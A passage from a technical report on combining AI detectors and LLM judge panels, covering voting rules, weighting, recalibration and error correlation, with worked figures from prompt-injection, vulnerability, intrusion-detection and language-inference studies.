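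| Flag if either does | 2.1 to 6.7 | 208 to 659 |
| Flag everything | above 6.7 | above 659 |

Union voting is the better choice under the formula on the test set if a miss is worse than about 2.1 false alarms, and most security teams would accept that it is. However, this result assumes independence, which can be checked against the published counts.

| Flagged by | Attacks, predicted | Attacks, actual | Benign, predicted | Benign, actual |
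|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 109 | 130 | 6 | 23 |
| Gemma only | 310 | 289 | 51 | 34 |
| Rules only | 21 | 0 | 44 | 27 |
| Neither | 60 | 81 | 399 | 416 |

If the rules and Gemma detected attacks independently, the rules would have caught about 21 of the attacks that Gemma missed. They caught none of them and added 27 false alarms. The rules matched only easy attacks, and Gemma had already caught all 180 of those. On this test set, adding the rules by union voting made the results worse, however missed attacks are weighed against false alarms.

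Gemma's flags were no more reliable when the rules also flagged the message. Of the messages that both flagged, 85% were attacks, compared with 89% of those that only Gemma flagged.

Part of this result comes from how Gosmar and Dahl built the test. The difficulty levels largely follow whether an attack contains the phrases in the rules, and many benign messages contain those phrases on purpose, so the rules might do better on real traffic. Also, with a sample of only 27, up to about a tenth of such flags could be attacks in the long run.

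### Union, majority and cascade with two models

Gosmar and Dahl compared several ways of combining the detectors. Each cell gives the number of attacks caught, out of 500, and the number of false alarms, out of 500.

| | With Gemma 4 | With Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 419 caught, 57 false alarms | 217 caught, 11 false alarms |
| Union of all three detectors (OR) | 419 caught, 84 false alarms | 276 caught, 58 false alarms |
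| Both rules and model (AND) | 130 caught, 23 false alarms | 99 caught, 3 false alarms |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 158 caught, 23 false alarms | 99 caught, 3 false alarms |
| Cascade | 419 caught, 57 false alarms | 232 caught, 23 false alarms |

Majority voting discarded most of the attacks the models found. The rules caught 130 attacks and the behavioural check caught 28, so most attacks that a model flagged had no second vote. Requiring the rules and the model to agree had the same effect.

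Union voting that added rules and a behavioural check to Qwen3 caught 59 more attacks than Qwen3 alone but raised 47 more false alarms. The counts imply that the rules added 31 of those attacks and all 47 false alarms, while the behavioural check added the other 28 attacks and no false alarms. Combining Qwen3 with only the behavioural check would have caught 245 attacks with 11 false alarms, missing fewer attacks than Qwen3 alone without raising more false alarms.

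The formula would have favoured adding the rules to Qwen3 even if a missed attack and a false alarm counted as equally bad, because it predicts 74 more attacks caught and 49 more false alarms. The increase in false alarms was almost as predicted, but the rules caught fewer than half the predicted number of new attacks. With both errors counted equally, the addition made the system slightly worse.

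#### Cascades

A *cascade* runs the detectors that need the least computation first and stops once the verdict is settled, as *CLASP* does. In Gosmar and Dahl's version, two of the four rules can flag a message on their own, and the model decides all other messages. They chose these two rules by reading the patterns, before looking at any results.

With Gemma, the cascade gave the same totals as the model alone. Its rules settled 89 of the 1,000 messages without calling the model. The model takes about 9.5 seconds per message on the test laptop, and the rules take a small fraction of a millisecond, so the cascade saves about 14 minutes out of 158. The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where fewer messages are attacks or quote them.

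With Qwen3, the same cascade saved time, caught 15 more attacks than the model alone and raised 12 more false alarms. Both detections and false alarms rose because the two rules flagged messages that Qwen3 would have passed.

The system can safely stop early if no possible verdicts from the remaining detectors would move the weighted sum across the cut-off. If misses and false alarms count equally and the classes are balanced, a match with the full set of rules adds 0.96 and a silence from Gemma subtracts 1.70, so the system would still have to call Gemma after a match. Stopping there would give the rules more influence than their error rates justify.

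### Recalibrate a cautious model before adding detectors

Qwen3's low recall came mostly from its cut-off. Gosmar and Dahl used the same cut-offs for both models, but Qwen3 tends to give lower risk scores. To correct for this, they split the conversations into two halves. On one half, they multiplied all of a model's cut-offs by the same factor and chose the factor that gave the highest F1. They tested the new cut-offs on the other half, which has 267 attacks and 244 benign messages.

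| On the second half | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original cut-offs | 85.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 4, cut-offs × 0.43 | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3, original cut-offs | 39.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3, cut-offs × 0.60 | 68.9% | 4.1% |

Lowering Qwen3's cut-offs caught 78 more attacks and raised only 6 more false alarms. Adding the other two detectors caught 59 more attacks but raised 47 more false alarms, on a test set twice as large. Lowering the cut-offs also takes almost no extra computation, because the scores already exist.

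Gemma gained much less, catching 12 more attacks but raising 10 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, so a team should choose its cut-offs by that comparison rather than by F1.

Recalibration also changes the weights. When Qwen3 raises no alert, it subtracts 0.55 from the score at the original cut-offs and 1.13 at the new ones, because the recalibrated model misses fewer attacks. A rule match adds 0.96, so if missed attacks and false alarms count equally, it can outweigh Qwen3's missing alert at the original cut-offs but not at the new ones. A team should therefore adjust each agent's cut-off before deciding which other agents to add.

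### Giving one model the power to flag alone

*Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* lets the raw-code model flag a function on its own, a rule of the same form as the one for agents A, B and C. On a test set in which half the functions are vulnerable, the rule was 78% accurate, compared with 73% for the raw-code model alone and 75% for majority voting.

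The other published figures do not fit the rule. Recall rises from 74% to 79% and precision from 72% to 77%, which would mean that the false-alarm rate fell from about 29% to 24%. The rate cannot fall, because the rule keeps every flag from the raw-code model and can only add more. The published recall and precision may be averages over vulnerable and harmless functions. If the accuracies are correct, recall rose by at least 10 percentage points, but the number of added false alarms is unknown.

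It is also unclear whether the raw-code model should have been allowed to flag code on its own. Agent A could do so in the earlier example because it rarely raised false alarms, but the raw-code model raised more of them than either of the others. If the models were independent and the published rates were right, majority voting would be more accurate, and the rule would be preferable only if a miss were worse than about two false alarms. The researchers do argue that misses are worse than false alarms. They also designed the rule after studying errors on the test set, so part of the gain may not carry over to other code.

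### Language models beside ordinary classifiers

An ensemble can combine language models with conventional classifiers that make different mistakes. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) combines four conventional classifiers with four differently prompted DeepSeek V4-Pro agents to recognise attacks in NSL-KDD, a public dataset of network connections. The conventional classifiers missed many attacks but raised few false alarms, while the language-model agents raised many more false alarms.

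Wang weighted each member by its marginal contribution, which is how much worse the ensemble does without it. Half the members received a weight of zero. The largest weight, 0.40, went to a language-model agent that was the second-weakest member on its own, because this method gives more weight to members that catch what the others miss.

| | Misses | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
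| Best single member (random forest) | 34.5% | about 2% | 78.9% |
| Unweighted average of all eight | 38.6% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Weighted ensemble | 29.6% | 13.1% | 77.3% |

The unweighted average missed more attacks and raised more false alarms than the random forest. The weighted ensemble's miss rate was about 5 percentage points lower, but its false alarm rate was about 11 points higher. Wang considers this a good trade for intrusion detection, where missed attacks do more harm than false alarms.

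Axelsson's comparison with random selection is less favourable to the ensemble, whose extra flags were hardly more informative than random ones. If a team kept the random forest's flags and also flagged a random 11% of the remaining connections, its false-alarm rate would rise to 13.1%, the same as the ensemble's, and its miss rate would fall to about 30.6%. The ensemble's miss rate was only one point lower, a difference of a few connections in a test of 700.

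In a separate test without language models, Wang combined five conventional classifiers that each saw a different part of the data. On UNSW-NB15, another intrusion dataset, the best member alone had a recall of 96.3%. Recall fell to 95.8% when the members' log-odds were added and to 95.4% with majority voting, though both methods had a slightly higher F1. On credit-card fraud, adding log-odds reduced recall from 84.4% to 81.5%. The members' scores were almost perfectly correlated in these tests, so combining them could add little.

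### Learning the combination from examples

Instead of calculating weights, a team can train the combination on labelled data. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three common methods, using five open code models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models are now old, but the methods are still used.

*Bagging* trains several copies of a model on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. *Boosting* trains copies one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier copies got wrong. The version Sun and colleagues used gives each copy a weight of ½ ln((1 − error) / error), half the weight Nitzan and Paroush derived. *Stacking* trains a second, usually much smaller model to turn the verdicts of several different models into one decision.

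The differences were clearest on ReVeal, a dataset in which about 10% of the functions are vulnerable. The counts of flaws and false alarms below are calculated from the published rates and a test set of 2,274 functions, 228 of them vulnerable.

| On ReVeal | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B alone | 68 | 91 |
| CodeLlama-7B with boosting | 95 | 169 |
| StarCoder2-15B alone | 71 | 104 |
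| StarCoder2-15B with boosting | 98 | 161 |
| Stacking with logistic regression | 28 | 19 |
| Dynamic Gated Stacking | 72 | 97 |

Boosting found more flaws with all five models, raising average recall from 29% to 39%, but precision fell for four of them. With CodeLlama-7B, it found 27 more flaws and raised 78 more false alarms. About a quarter of the additional flags were therefore correct, compared with about 8% for random picks from the functions the model had not originally flagged. Unlike the intrusion-detection ensemble, boosting added useful information, probably because it changed how the models learned as well as how they voted.

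Bagging reduced recall for all five models. Each model found less than a third of the flaws, so a majority of its copies would usually miss a flaw that one copy found.

Logistic regression learns one weight per model and a constant, so it has the same form as the log-likelihood rule. It doesn't require the models to be independent, because it can give less weight to models that repeat each other. Yet it cut recall to 12%. One likely reason is the usual cut-off of 50%, which treats missed detections and false alarms as equally bad and is very strict when only one function in ten is vulnerable. Its accuracy was 90.4%, but flagging nothing would have scored 90.0%. A lower cut-off would have found more flaws, though Sun and colleagues did not report one.

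The paper's own method, Dynamic Gated Stacking, reads the code and chooses which model should judge it, so the best agent for each item can decide, rather than the best one overall. It did much better than the other forms of stacking on ReVeal, but it found only one more flaw than StarCoder2 alone, with slightly fewer false alarms.

On Devign, where nearly half of the functions are vulnerable, combining helped more consistently. Boosting raised StarCoder2's recall from 65.6% to 71.1% and its precision from 56.9% to 58.6%.

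### Weighted voting in smart-contract audits

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. In *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five small, fine-tuned models to name the most serious flaws in each of 108 contracts. They gave each model a weight based on its past performance. A finding was a type of flaw in a particular function, and its score was the sum of the weights of the models that reported it. The ensemble reported the five findings with the highest scores.

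They also tested an unweighted count that uses the models' order of reliability only to break ties. The table shows how often the known flaw ranked first or in the top five.

| | Top finding | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder alone | 38% | 56% |
| Weighted voting | 9% | 56% |
| Unweighted voting with tie-breaking | 40% | 60% |

Weighted voting did no better than DeepSeek-Coder alone on the top five findings and much worse on the top finding. The unweighted vote did better than both, but its lead of 4 percentage points over DeepSeek-Coder is only about four contracts. The paper's headline gain of 19% over single models is therefore not measured against the best one.

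All 108 contracts are vulnerable, so the test cannot measure how often the ensemble would flag a safe contract. Each contract has only one labelled flaw, so at least four of any five findings for a contract do not match a label. Nobody checked whether these unmatched findings were real flaws.

### Setting the weights from a team's own tests

The weights are only as accurate as the error rates used to set them. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* (1997) notes that these rates are often unavailable, and proposes estimating them from the ensemble's own decisions, using only those that appear reliable. This method needs no labels, but a labelled test set is safer, because if all the agents miss the same attack, the method may count the miss as a correct dismissal and give them more weight.

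Small counts can produce extreme weights. The behavioural check in Gosmar and Dahl's main test flagged 28 attacks and no benign messages, so the formula gives its flag an infinite weight. Adding one half to each count, a common remedy, reduces the weight to about 4.0, but that is still far too high for other traffic. Almost all conversations in the main test were a single message long, so the check had few chances to raise a false alarm. In a second test with longer conversations, it flagged 94 of 289 attack messages and 150 of 668 benign ones, many of them in conversations with legitimate repeated questions. These counts give its flag a weight of only 0.37.

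With two or three agents, a team can avoid assuming independence by counting the threats and harmless items that received each combination of verdicts, as in the table for Gemma and the rules. For each combination, the team divides the share of all threats that received it by the share of all harmless items that received it, and flags the combination if the ratio is at least (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate. The team should then compare this rule with the best single agent on items left out of the counts.

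Three agents have only 8 combinations of verdicts, but ten agents have 1,024, and most of these would contain too few test items to be informative. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to agents whose errors are correlated, but the extended rule needs a correlation for every group of two or more agents. Ten agents would require 1,013 correlations for threats and another 1,013 for harmless items.

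## Check whether the agents make the same mistakes

Most of the calculations for vote thresholds and weights assumed that agents err independently. In practice, agents often miss the same flaws, and no threshold or weighting can recover a flaw that no agent reports. A team can measure this overlap to find out how much of the predicted gain it will get and whether another agent is worth its cost.

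### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors vote independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 78% of the time, a vote of nine 90%, and a vote of 25 about 98%.

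*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes this theorem as the intuition behind judge panels, in which several language models vote on whether a piece of work is correct. The theorem is also a special case of the *k*-of-*n* formula, in which agents are as reliable on threats as on harmless items.

Two agents are independent if, among the threats, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, and if the same holds for false alarms among the harmless items. Two good agents will still agree on most items, even if they are independent, because both flag most threats and pass most harmless items.

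If the agents' mistakes aren't independent, a majority vote can be right less often than each agent alone. Suppose three agents judge ten items. All three are right about four of them. Only one agent is right about each of the other six, and each agent is right about two of those six. Each agent is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40%.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

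To measure how far two agents share their errors, write 1 for each item that an agent gets wrong and 0 for each item it gets right. If the agents' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the correlation of their errors is:

correlation = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 if they are both wrong as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. For example, if two agents each miss 40% of threats, they would be expected to miss the same 16% by chance. If they actually miss the same 25.6%, the correlation is (0.256 − 0.16) / 0.24 = 0.4.

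The *effective number of votes* converts the average correlation between pairs of agents into a panel size:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × mean correlation)

The formula comes from survey sampling. If each vote has variance σ², the average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1) × mean correlation, so the average of correlated votes varies as much as the average of fewer independent ones.

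At a mean correlation of 0.39, five agents have 5 / 2.56 = 1.95 effective votes and nine have 9 / 4.12 = 2.18, so the four extra agents add less than a quarter of an effective vote. A panel of any size cannot have more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, effective votes.

The formula doesn't measure how accurate the agents are. Nine agents that each toss a coin have nine effective votes but provide no information, so a team still needs to know each agent's recall and false-alarm rate.

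### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli measured these quantities for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

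To estimate what independent voting would have achieved, Kohli also worked out how often each judge confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated independent votes with those error rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy (majority) | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
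| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Gap between prediction and panel (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On MNLI, the panel's lead over its best member is within noise. On the other two datasets, the best judge did better alone.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%.

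Some of these shared errors may reflect unclear questions. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a dataset with fixed answers in which judges pick the better of two replies.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94. Kohli gave each new prompt to all nine judges, so these tests don't show whether agents with different roles would share fewer errors.

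Language inference is very different from security work because its labels depend on how people read a sentence and it has no rare threats. Kohli notes that correlation may differ in code review, so a panel of vulnerability scanners could have more or fewer than two effective votes. But the measurements can be repeated on any labelled test set, and the results are a reason not to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

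### Why better weights recovered little

Kohli tried to close the gap with other aggregation rules. One was the Dawid–Skene method (1979), which estimates each judge's error rates without using the correct answers. It starts from provisional answers, measures how often each judge disagrees with them, gives more weight to the judges that seem reliable, and repeats until the results stop changing. When judges share errors, their agreement can lead the method to overestimate their accuracy. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap.

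Weighting each judge by its accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. This is a weak test of weighting, because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weighted vote was close to a simple majority.

A third method used the measured correlations to set the weights. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

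Giving all the weight to the best judge closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. This is itself a weighting scheme, so the result counts against Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. A team needs labelled items to identify the best judge, and if it uses the same items to measure that judge's accuracy, the estimate will be slightly too high.

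Removing a judge can also make a panel more accurate. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the panel's accuracy on MNLI rose by 1.3 points. Gemini was about as accurate as the average judge, but its errors often coincided with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three could outvote judges that were right. Six of the nine possible removals improved accuracy, most of them only slightly.

### Different companies, similar errors

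Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce correlation in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, also from different families, had the lowest correlation at 0.16, so the companies' names alone were not enough to predict which pairs would be least correlated.

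*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also found a lower average correlation between models from different families than between models from the same family, but the two ranges overlapped substantially for models of similar size.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time in the second (13% expected by chance).

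Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. Replacing every agent with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more alike across agents. One model from Google and one from the company Writer also gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

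This measure does not work for yes-or-no verdicts, because two agents that are both wrong about an item must have given the same answer. For those verdicts, the useful measure is how often both agents are wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that a better voting rule could reach that level. With yes-or-no verdicts, at least one voter is right whenever the voters disagree, so 15 coin tosses would score even higher on this measure.

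### Repeated runs share even more errors

When one model judges the same item several times, its errors are likely to be more correlated than those of different models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. Errors in repeated runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

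The researchers predicted the accuracy of each vote with a *beta-binomial* model. An ordinary binomial model assumes that a run has the same probability *p* of being right on every item. The beta-binomial model gives each item its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p*. If ρ is the correlation between runs, the distribution's two parameters are:

α = *p* × (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − *p*) × (1/ρ − 1)

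When ρ is close to 0, every item has a probability close to *p*, and the runs are nearly independent. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every item has a probability close to 0 or 1, so the model gives the same answer each time and further runs add almost nothing. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three runs is right 78.4% of the time when the runs are independent, 72.2% when their correlation is 0.4, and 70.4% when it is 0.7.

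On LLMBar, this model's predictions typically differed from the observed accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence. Voting among different models was also less accurate than independence predicts.

In one published example, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small rise is within noise, so the example is less informative than it looks. Because the model was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have reduced its accuracy to about 43%.

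High correlation matters less for union voting. In the earlier example, the model finds half of the flaws in every run and each of the others with a 20% chance per run, which gives a correlation of 0.67 between runs. Five runs then count as only 1.4 effective votes, but their union raises recall from 0.60 to 0.84.

### Better than the average judge, but rarely than the best

Earlier results seemed to favour panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) at judging whether an answer matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

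| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. Part of the panel's lead came from the prompt GPT-4 was given, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

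Whether a panel is compared with its average member or its best one explains most of the difference between the two studies. Kohli reconciles them this way, but says that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, when they mainly compared it with GPT-4, which was not on the panel. In both studies, the panel did better than its average member. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel scored 72.0%. Against its best member, Verga and colleagues' panel won narrowly twice and lost narrowly once, while Kohli's tied once and lost twice.

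Haiku was the best member of the panel on two of the datasets and Command R was the best on the third, so a team without labelled items could easily choose the wrong agent. For such a team, a panel is a reasonable precaution. A team that has tested its agents can choose the best one and should use a panel only if it does better than that agent.

### What correlation does to union voting

These studies all concern majority votes or averages. Under union voting, a second agent adds less recall if it misses the same issues as the first, but it also adds fewer false alarms if it raises the same ones.

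Suppose two agents each have a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If their verdicts are independent within each class, both miss 16% of threats, so union voting has a recall of 0.84. Both flag 1% of harmless items, so its false-alarm rate is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. If their verdicts instead have a correlation of 0.4 within each class, both miss 25.6% of threats and both flag 4.6% of harmless items. Union voting then has a recall of 0.744 and a false-alarm rate of 0.154.

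More generally, if two agents have the same recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, adding the second one has these effects:

- Recall rises by *r*(1 − *r*) × (1 − correlation of misses).
- The false-alarm rate rises by *f*(1 − *f*) × (1 − correlation of false alarms).

If both correlations are equal, they reduce the second agent's additional detections and additional false alarms in the same proportion, so the number of additional false alarms per additional threat detected stays the same. This ratio changes only if one correlation is higher than the other. The last column assumes a base rate of 1% and compares union voting with one agent alone.

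| Correlation of misses | Correlation of false alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Extra false alarms per extra threat found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.840 | 0.190 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.744 | 0.154 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.696 | 0.181 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.816 | 0.136 | 17 |

In the third row, the agents miss the same threats but raise different false alarms, which is the worst case for union voting. A team that considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms should add the second agent in every case except this one.

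Correlation also makes two matching flags weaker evidence of a threat. At this base rate, about 27% of the items that both agents flag are threats if the agents are independent. With a correlation of 0.4 in both classes, that falls to 9%, compared with 6% of the items that a given agent flags. A team that requires both agents to agree should therefore expect many more false alarms than the binomial formula predicts.

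### Measurements on security tasks

Few security studies report the correlation of misses and of false alarms separately. For Gemma and the text patterns in Gosmar and Dahl's test, the published counts give correlations of 0.26 on attacks and 0.36 on benign messages. The patterns caught no attack that Gemma missed, so 0.26 is the highest correlation possible for two detectors with such different recall. For agents with very different recall, the number of new threats an added agent catches is therefore a better guide than the correlation.

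*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared the false alarms that five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised when examining computer logs from 51 scenarios. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models, and 19 came from at least four. The researchers suggest that an ensemble could therefore reduce false alarms.

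Their counts support this only in comparison with the average model. In the alert-triage scenarios from OpTC, a public dataset of logs, every model caught all five attacks. Requiring four votes would also have caught all five, with 14 false alarms on 145 harmless sections of log. The models averaged 56 false alarms each, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini raised only 12 each, so either alone would have done slightly better than the vote.

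Majority voting would have found fewer cases of lateral movement, where an attacker spreads from one computer to another, than Gemini 2.5 Flash found alone. The OpTC scenarios contained 19 cases, and Gemini found 7. The five models made only 18 correct detections in total, and a majority vote needs three per case, so it could have found at most 6.

Models that share only a few false alarms are not necessarily independent. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised 30 false alarms and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 33, in about 61,000 log lines. If they had picked lines at random, they would almost certainly have had none in common, so even one shared false alarm would suggest a common cause.

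Anand and colleagues found one such cause when they read the models' explanations. In 18 of the 19 widely shared false alarms, the models relied on suspicious names, such as "login_keys_64bit.bat" for a harmless script. Changing the form of the data seemed to change the errors more. When models saw the same activity both as raw logs and in a condensed format, only one of 75 false alarms occurred in both. An ensemble could use this by giving its agents different versions of the same log.

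The researchers did not measure how often agents missed the same attacks, partly because an agent that misses an attack gives no explanation to study. A team with a list of known attacks can still record which agents missed each one.

The evidence for code is mixed. *QuiLL* (2025) found that models detected largely the same vulnerabilities. Weaker models correctly explained a smaller subset of the same flaws, and no model correctly explained certain others. If another agent already makes all of an agent's correct findings, adding that agent to a union vote can add only false alarms.

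Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that their five models often missed vulnerable functions that another model had caught. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* reports similar differences between models that read raw code, syntax trees and execution paths, but its chart exaggerates them by showing only the half of the test set where the models disagreed most. Models that guess at random would also catch different flaws, so such findings are useful only if the extra flags each model adds are more accurate than random ones.

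### Measuring the overlap in a team's own ensemble

A team should calculate the correlation between the agents' errors separately for threats and harmless items. Pooling the two classes can be misleading even if the agents are independent within each class. Suppose two independent agents each have a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, and half of the items are threats. Their pooled errors have a correlation of 0.19 because both agents make most of their errors on harmless items. If one of them instead has a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the pooled correlation is −0.19. The agents then seem to correct each other's mistakes, but the correlation is negative only because one agent flags items less readily than the other.

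*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measures misses separately, using factual claims instead of security data. Three small models tried to spot false claims. Their misses had a mean correlation of 0.40 on claims with a wrong number and 0.37 on claims with a wrong name. Zhou and Lin then looked only at claims that GPT-4o had correctly rejected, to leave out those that might be hard for any model. Of these, 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number were missed by all three models, 3 times as often as independence predicts, and 3.1% of those with a wrong name, 18 times as often.

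Such ratios can be unstable when misses are rare. In a third group of claims, the ratio was 55, based on a single claim that all three judges missed. A team should therefore report the number of shared misses beside the ratio. Correlations are also unreliable on small samples. Chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 2 / √*n* on *n* items, which is 0.28 for 50 threats and 0.14 for 200.

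The labels must come from a source other than the agents. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 60 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, judged 600 answers. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on an answer, the researchers used the majority verdict as the correct label. They labeled 553 of the 600 answers this way, so any error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

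The team next compares the ensemble with its best member, on items not used to choose that member or the voting rule. Going through the disagreements is often more informative than comparing totals. When Yuan and colleagues did this for smart contracts, their ensemble found some integer-overflow flaws that the best model had missed, but missed two others that the model had found. Most of the flaws that both missed involved access control. An agent that is good at access control might therefore add more to this ensemble than another overflow specialist, which would probably add little.

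Before adding an agent by union voting, the team should test it on the items that the current ensemble does not flag. Suppose the test set has 200 threats and 1,000 harmless items, and the ensemble misses 40 of the threats. Candidate X has a recall of 70% but finds only 4 of those 40, and it adds 30 false alarms. Candidate Y has a recall of 30% but finds 16 of them, and it adds 50 false alarms. If 1% of items in deployment are threats, X would add about 149 false alarms per extra threat found, and Y about 62. Y is therefore the better addition despite its much lower recall. If the team considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms, it should add neither.

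If no candidate agent finds what the ensemble misses, giving the existing agents more information may help. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges a trusted reference text for each claim, there were no longer any wrong numbers or names that all three missed. Agents that review code might share fewer misses if they could read the functions that call the suspicious one.

The team should repeat these measurements when the type of threat changes. Zhou and Lin's judges rarely missed the same self-contradictory claims, so the panel seemed trustworthy. When the false claims contained wrong numbers instead, a majority of the judges accepted about 43% of them.

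## Correct judge panels that approve too readily or reject too readily

A judge panel will tend to approve bad work, such as a faulty patch or a wrong code review comment, if most of its models do. Adding more models with the same tendency will not correct this.

For a judge panel, bad work is the threat to detect, so approving bad work is a miss and rejecting good work is a false alarm. Many studies of judges treat good work as the positive class, so their "true negative rate", the share of bad work that a judge rejects, is what this report calls recall.

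The consequences reverse if the work being judged is a vulnerability report. Approving a false report raises a false alarm about the code, while rejecting a true one leaves a real flaw in place. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library.

### How voting changes a shared leaning

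Suppose 14 independent judges each reject 25% of bad work and 4% of good work. The *k*-of-*n* formula gives the panel's rates:

| Objections needed to reject | Bad work rejected | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 25% | 4% |
| 7 of 14 | 4% | almost none |
| 4 of 14 | 48% | 0.2% |

A majority vote pushes any rate below one half towards zero, so a panel of these lenient judges is even more lenient than its individual members. Strict judges can benefit from the same effect if each rejects less than half of all good work and they do not mostly reject the same items.

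Shared errors weaken the effect in both directions, so a real panel stays closer to its average member than the table suggests.

### Fourteen lenient judges

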